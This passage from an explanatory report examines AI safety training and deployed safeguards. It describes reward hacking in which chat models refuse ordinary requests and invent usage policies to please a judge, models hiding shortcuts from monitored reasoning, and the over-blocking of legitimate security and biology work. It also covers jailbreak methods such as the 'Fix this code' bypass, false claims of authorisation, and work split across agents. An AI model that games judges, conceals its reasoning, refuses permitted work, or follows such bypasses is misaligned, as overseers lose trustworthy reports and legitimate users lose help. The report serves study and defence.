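| DeepSeek 1.5B, TARS | 19.2% | 44.6% | 92.4% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, IPO | 15.6% | 18.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, RAPO | 5.7% | 5.6% | 93.6% |

RAPO resisted the most attacks on both models. Over-refusal rose by 9 percentage points on Qwen and by 2 on DeepSeek. The WildJailbreak result is weak evidence about unseen attacks, because 300 of the training prompts came from the same research project as that test. SorryBench is a fairer test, and RAPO beat IPO by only 2 points on it with Qwen.

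RAPO was less effective against two adaptive attacks, in which a second model keeps rewording the request. These succeeded 17% and 19% of the time against a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained with RAPO, compared with 3.7% for SorryBench's fixed attacks. One competing method did slightly better against the first attack, at 14%. On DeepSeek, the same attacks succeeded 15% and 14% of the time with RAPO, compared with at least 39% and 20% with the alternatives. The attacking model was also small, so a stronger one would probably succeed more often.

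The judge in each case was the original model with special instructions. Before training, the DeepSeek model answered 66% of plain harmful requests in one benchmark, yet its own verdicts helped to reduce this to 9%. The model seems to have been able to detect more harm than its answers showed, and the training linked that ability to refusal. However, the training data already separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the judge did not have to find every harmful prompt by itself.

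Rewarding the answer reduced successful attacks more than rewarding the reasoning. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time after the initial fine-tuning. Rewarding only the reasoning reduced this to 34.4%, rewarding only the answer to 22.3%, and rewarding both to 15.8%. A model can evidently learn to write a suitable safety analysis that has little effect on its answer.

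### Attackers that train alongside the defender

All of the methods so far use a fixed set of prompts. A developer can instead train an attacker model to write them and let a judge score each exchange. The attacker earns a reward when the judge finds the answer harmful, and the defender earns one when it does not:

min over defenders of max over attackers of P(judge finds the answer harmful)

This resembles the min-max formula for adversarial training, but here the attacker is a language model that also learns from every round and writes ordinary text. The methods described earlier mostly search for a new change to each prompt instead.

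An invented example shows why a moving attacker can help. Suppose that a defender can divide its training between role-play attacks and attacks disguised as code, and that its weaknesses change in proportion:

| Training | Role-play attacks that succeed | Code attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All on role play | 5% | 40% |
| All on code | 50% | 10% |
| 53% on role play, 47% on code | 26% | 26% |

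A developer who trained and tested only on role play would measure an attack success rate of 5%, while an attacker who switched to code would succeed 40% of the time. If the attacker can switch during training, the defender has to shift its effort too. If this process settles, it does so at the mixture in the last row, where the attacker gains nothing by switching. The worst case falls from 40% to 26%, although the defender becomes weaker against role play. A third disguise that the attacker never discovers would not appear in the table.

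In self-play, a single model plays both attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses this method and argues that a defender at equilibrium would respond safely to any attack. This result would be better than the 26% in the example because a model can in principle refuse every harmful request, however it is worded. But nothing ensures that real training reaches such an equilibrium. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses two separate models whose goals are not exact opposites. Its judge compares pairs of answers, which may be easier than giving each answer a reliable score.

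In the *MIXAT* experiments, adversarial training gave more protection when the attacks changed along with the model than when the researchers had generated them all in advance. OpenAI's automated attackers, described earlier, follow a similar principle at a much larger scale. However, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning may keep repeating attacks that work, and it learns to exploit the judge's mistakes as readily as the defender's. If the judge wrongly labels a harmless answer as harmful, the attacker will produce more prompts that lead to such answers, and the defender will learn to refuse those prompts.

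### Learning to satisfy the judge

A model can find a judge's mistakes without deliberately looking for them, because it produces many answers during training and reinforcement learning makes whichever ones score well more common. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score rises but the behaviour the developer wanted does not become more common.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give an example that involves refusals. They treated the scores of a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller judges to imitate them. They then used each small judge to train a chat model on general requests, and checked the results with gpt-oss-120b.

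When the small judge gave a score immediately, the chat model's reward kept rising while its score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Chat models trained with judges that reasoned first also scored very highly with gpt-oss-120b, but they did so by using a trick. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that it supposedly broke, and added an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate. This happened even though the judge's instructions included a rule meant to prevent answers that merely aim for high scores.

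The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On a creative-writing benchmark scored by GPT-4.1, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model achieved 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves well. The requests were ordinary rather than malicious, so the direct danger is over-refusal. A safety judge that gives high scores to confident references to a policy could reward the same behaviour, and a test of attack success would not detect the problem.

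A judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not reveal the problem either. One judge that scored answers immediately had an agreement score of 87.8 with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect, and a smaller judge that reasoned first had 85.9. Yet training with the first judge led to obvious reward hacking, while training with the second led only to the subtler trick. Training is a much harder test of a judge than a fixed test because it keeps searching for answers that score well.

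### Making the judge harder to fool

Developers can train the judge adversarially too. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that writes bad answers with high scores. To find them without human labels, they compared the target reward model with a second one. If the target's score *R*₁ is above its average for ordinary answers to that prompt, the attacker receives:

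attack reward = *R*₁ − *λ* × *R*₂

Here *R*₂ is the second model's score, and *λ* is usually above 1. With *λ* = 1.5, an answer that both models score at 1 gets a reward of −0.5, while an answer that the target scores at 1 and the second model scores at −2 gets a reward of 4. The attacker therefore learns to look for answers on which the two models disagree strongly.

The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. The models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. Methods that swap words for synonyms or change the style of an answer did much worse in a controlled test.

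The researchers then added about 1,000 of these bad answers to the training data, each paired with a better one, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. With the new reward models, RLHF could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared, which is a substantial improvement but not a complete fix. The second round of attacks used the same method as the first, so the result does not show how the reward model would do against a different attacker. That method would also miss any mistake that both reward models make.

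Bukharin and colleagues studied the general quality of answers, not whether they were harmful. The same approach might help with a safety judge, whose worst mistakes would be accepting harmful answers that look safe. But two judges trained on similar data could share those mistakes, as two classifiers with a common origin can.

### When the judge scores the model's reasoning

A judge that reads a model's written reasoning has more information, but rewarding or penalising that reasoning can make it less honest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the scoring had access to the model's reasoning. Google analysed the run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of such training.

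Words associated with shortcuts to a high reward became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring excluded the reasoning, so scoring the reasoning probably caused the model to mention them less often.

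These figures also show that a monitor that counted alarming words would have been misleading, because it would have reported a large improvement. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

The experiment studied shortcuts for gaming a task, not responses to malicious prompts, so it does not show that safety training makes models hide their recognition of harm. But if a judge penalises a model for reasoning towards a harmful answer, the model could learn either to stop giving the answer or to give it without writing out that reasoning. RAPO rewards a visible safety analysis, so a model could similarly learn to write the analysis just to satisfy the judge.

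Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduces this risk but may not remove it. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final answer, and it stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning as well. Developers who train on a judge's verdicts therefore need some evidence unaffected by the training, such as human review or a detector whose verdicts they never use as a reward. They would also benefit from being able to predict which habits a reward will spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

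## What have deployed systems shown about new attacks and wrongly blocked requests?

Strong safeguards have made broad jailbreaks of some deployed systems slow and expensive to find. They have also blocked many legitimate requests, and real attackers have often got models to help just by claiming to have permission. Much of the difficulty comes from requests that attackers and defenders would word the same way. The best-documented example is Claude Fable 5, which the US government restricted for 18 days in June 2026 over a bypass that some security experts regarded as ordinary defensive work.

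### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, ran classifiers that could block a request or an answer during the conversation, and looked for patterns of misuse afterwards. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

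On 12 June, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a security researcher had bypassed Claude Fable 5's filters in under 48 hours and extracted manuals for cyberattacks and chemical processes.

The report that alarmed the US government came from researchers at Amazon. Anthropic showed it privately to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

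On 12 June, the government issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

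According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests instead. The 99% figure covers one known technique, and Anthropic gives no figure for variants of the Amazon technique or for the increase in false alarms. Sangfor's updates to its own guard, described earlier, helped little against other kinds of attack.

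### Two readings of the bypass

Critics could say that a small change in wording defeated Fable 5's safeguards within days. Kahn (2026) described the technique in Fortune as three words, "Fix this code". The system had refused to look for security flaws but agreed to repair them, which requires finding them first. This looks like the sensitivity to wording that researchers have found in smaller guard models.

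Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* adds that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic said it expected someone to find one eventually.

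Moussouris goes further and argues that the prompts worked because they were legitimate requests. Defenders constantly find flaws, fix them and test the repairs, and a model that could not help with this would be worse at defence. CyberScoop reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this bypass was not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence about whether the safeguards recognised the request correctly, because a classifier can misjudge a request whose answer is freely available. The different responses to "review" and "fix" suggest a mistake, but the mistake may have been the refusal. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of uses that its classifiers are not meant to block, including debugging and fixing simple or already identified flaws. A classifier that stops the Amazon technique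 has to block requests very similar to these permitted uses, which could explain the extra false alarms.

The comparison also covers only Amazon's report, not the chemical processes that Europa Press mentioned. Anthropic said on 12 June that the bypasses disclosed to it had produced benign answers or minor findings, but outsiders have little published evidence to check this claim.

### Why the safeguards block harmless requests

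The probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks make up what it calls its "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, because the underlying model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its published policy divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

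| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, though some fall within the margin |

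A "dual use" request can serve good or bad purposes. A company may pay a specialist to break into its network and report the weaknesses, and that specialist will ask a model the same questions a criminal would. Anthropic writes that the difference is who does the work and with what authorisation. A classifier that reads only the text of the request cannot check either.

A simple calculation shows why a developer might still block such a request. Let *q* be the share of people sending it who are attackers, *H* the harm from helping one attacker, and *C* the cost of blocking one legitimate user. Blocking does less damage overall if:

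*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

Suppose that one sender in 1,000 is an attacker and that helping an attacker is 5,000 times as bad as blocking a legitimate user. The left side is then 5*C* and the right side about 1*C*, so the developer should block the request even though 99.9% of the senders are legitimate. Both groups send the same text, so the developer would need information about the sender, rather than a better analysis of the prompt, to tell them apart. If the developer verified users and only one in 100,000 verified users was an attacker, the left side would fall to 0.05*C* and the developer should answer them.

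These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the formula explains two of Anthropic's choices. Passing a blocked request to a weaker model reduces *C*, which makes a wide margin easier to justify. Verifying users reduces *q*, so the company can offer trusted professionals more permissive access.

One of Anthropic's categories also depends on what other models can do. The company wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, but to allow it to find the rest. The right label for a request can therefore change when a competitor releases a better model.

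### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The safety margin also stops some jailbreaks. For example, a classifier might score requests from 0 to 100, with seriously harmful requests scoring at least 80. If the blocking threshold is 70, a disguise that lowers every score by 20 could lower a harmful request from 80 to 60 and let it through. If the threshold is 30, the same disguise would unblock only requests that originally scored between 30 and 50, most of which are harmless.

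Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it works only on requests in the margin or sometimes on ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. On 30 June, the company considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor. The margin offers less protection if a disguise changes the scores of harmful requests much more than those of borderline ones. A code that hides the harmful content might do this.

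The dispute in June was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and combines scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
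- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could learn about it

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it gets a 0 whatever its other scores would have been. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before then would have been severe, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

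That bypass would score at or near the bottom of the scale, going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report. The scale is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it does not measure how well a system recognises malicious prompts. If a classifier missed an openly malicious request, the failure would still score 0 if the answer was available elsewhere. The scale is also an early draft, and one of its main authors is the company whose model caused the dispute.

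### Fewer blocks on biology questions

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked because the company's assessments had found that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmful and beneficial work can look alike in biology too. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

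The company chose to release the model with a crude filter and refine it later, since a better one would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe the permitted uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data. The update came out on 7 August. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology questions to a less capable model with the update than before it.

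Fable 5 itself should now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, test results and school biology. Anthropic meant to keep blocking harmful requests and dual-use research in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. These requests still go to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

An 85% reduction means the new classifier diverts about 150 questions for every 1,000 the old one diverted. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no detection rates from before and after the change. Without those rates, readers can't easily tell how much of the improvement comes from better recognition and how much from a narrower definition of what to block. Both probably contributed, since examples of permitted content also made Anthropic's earlier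 chemistry classifiers work better.

### What has changed in cybersecurity

Complaints about the cybersecurity classifiers continued after Fable 5 returned. In July, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". The founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios that the interventions were one reason its users wanted to rely less on Claude.

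Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, at the start of September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session and 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, though the second number may repeat the August figure. The developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails found some independent support for the cybersecurity change in their coding test, noting that Fable 5.1 "does security work now" (Ruby on Rails, 2026). But Fable 5.1 completed 58 of 63 runs and Fable 5 had completed 57, so the blocks had not lowered the older model's score much on that test.

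Anthropic kept a safety margin even though interventions fell. In its documentation for the new model, the company says it chose a wider margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cybersecurity. The classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic also reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is weaker than its June claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because critical is the highest level on its proposed scale and a jailbreak could be serious without reaching it.

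### How much effort does a jailbreak take?

Outside tests provide better evidence of robustness than a developer's own statements. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

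That result supports Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks, at least for attackers who have limited money and use FAR.AI's methods. It is less reassuring about a state or well-funded criminal group, which could easily spend more than $14,000.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems before and after release, measures effort in experts' time. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, whose first edition from December 2025 is still the latest, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts tried to find a universal jailbreak that would make each system answer requests about biological misuse:

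| | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time needed | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Method | A publicly known weakness | A new universal jailbreak |

The effort rose about 40-fold, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than an expert. Two systems are too few to establish a trend. AISI does not name them, and it found large differences between the safeguards of systems released at about the same time, so part of the gap may reflect how much each developer invested in safety. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then.

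Within a single system, jailbreaks were also often much easier to find outside biology, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably more robust. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into defences.

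Experts' time may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, an attack may require more computation and less expert time.

### What real attackers typed

Many real attackers do not seem to need the elaborate disguises that laboratory attackers often use. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published a study of prompt logs and other files that attackers had accidentally left exposed while using tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers relied mostly on closed models, whose developers can run classifiers and update them.

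Talos found that most of the time, attackers simply said they had permission to do what they were asking for, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding. Some attackers claimed to own the target, while others described their work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay people to report flaws. These claims often worked without proof.

In one case, a user was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The user then claimed that the addresses belonged to a website's own former members. The model accepted this without verification, reversed its judgement and invented an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted the claim.

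A model can also recognise a malicious request too late. Another user asked for tools to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test defences on a home network. The model started to resist after signs emerged that the user controlled nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions, but it had already supplied the basic tool.

In other logs, a model was inconsistent about which requests it refused from the same person. It refused to run one exploit without written authorisation and declined to make a form for stealing passwords. In other conversations, it carried out active attacks after brief claims such as "my own server", and it ran a password-guessing program that tried about 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked.

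Some attackers avoided objections by dividing the work. One group used more than a dozen AI agents and gave each only a small part of the operation, described in neutral words. Talos found little or no sign of resistance. A classifier that judges each request separately is unlikely to recognise such an attack. A check that combines evidence from many conversations, as Anthropic's self-assessment system does, should do better if at least some of the pieces look suspicious.

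A refusal did not always end the attack either. When a model refused to look for weaknesses in a small app that runs inside the messaging service Telegram, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. In at least one case, the resulting AI agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users. The large differences FAR.AI found between models matter because an attacker who fails against a well-defended system can try a weaker one.

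The logs also contain work that models were probably right to help with. One user, whom Talos judged to be a legitimate researcher, gave the model a detailed list of what a bug bounty programme allowed and produced more than 40 findings with evidence. In other cases, Talos analysts could not tell from the logs whether a user was working for a client or had invented one to get around the safeguards. A classifier that has to decide within seconds often has less information than the analysts did.

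Talos concludes that safeguards "did not provide much protection", but the study gives no overall success rate. Its sample consists of attackers careless enough to expose their files, who may also be less skilled at avoiding refusals. But people who gave up after a refusal would have left little to find, so the sample may undercount failures. The study is good evidence that simple lies often work, but it is weak evidence of their success rate.

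### Why field evidence cannot separate training from classifiers

Logs and incidents contain evidence that laboratory tests usually miss. Harmful prompts in a benchmark are labelled in advance, so the benchmark rarely tests whether a model should believe a claim that might be true. Benchmarks also tend to score single conversations, whereas some of the attackers in Talos's study worked with a model over many sessions. Only real use shows how many legitimate customers a safeguard frustrates, or where attackers go after a refusal.

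But in a deployed system, training and classifiers act on the same requests. If an attacker gets a harmful answer, the model failed to refuse and no classifier stopped it, but the classifier may have missed the request or may not have covered that subject. If the attacker gets nothing, a classifier may have blocked a prompt that the model would have refused anyway. Jordan could separate blocks from refusals because some developers report the cause of each, but those reports don't show what the other layer would have done.

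Comparisons over time have a similar problem, because developers usually change several things at once. AISI attributes the improvement in biological safeguards to better safety training, additional monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks, but does not estimate how much each contributed. Fable 5.1 is a new model with new safeguards, so its lower number of interventions and its resistance to attack cannot be attributed to any one layer.

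Fable 5's return in July is closer to a controlled comparison, because Anthropic describes a new classifier but no retraining of the model. The higher block rate for the Amazon technique therefore probably came from the classifier, and is not evidence that the model itself became better at recognising malicious requests.

A developer could measure how much the classifiers and safety training each contribute by replaying real attackers' conversations with the classifiers switched off, then with safety training removed, as Sharma and colleagues did with prompts from their red-teamers. Talos's logs would suit this test because they contain false claims of permission that attackers have used. The developer would also need similar requests from verified security professionals, to check that the system doesn't resist false claims simply by rejecting true ones as well.
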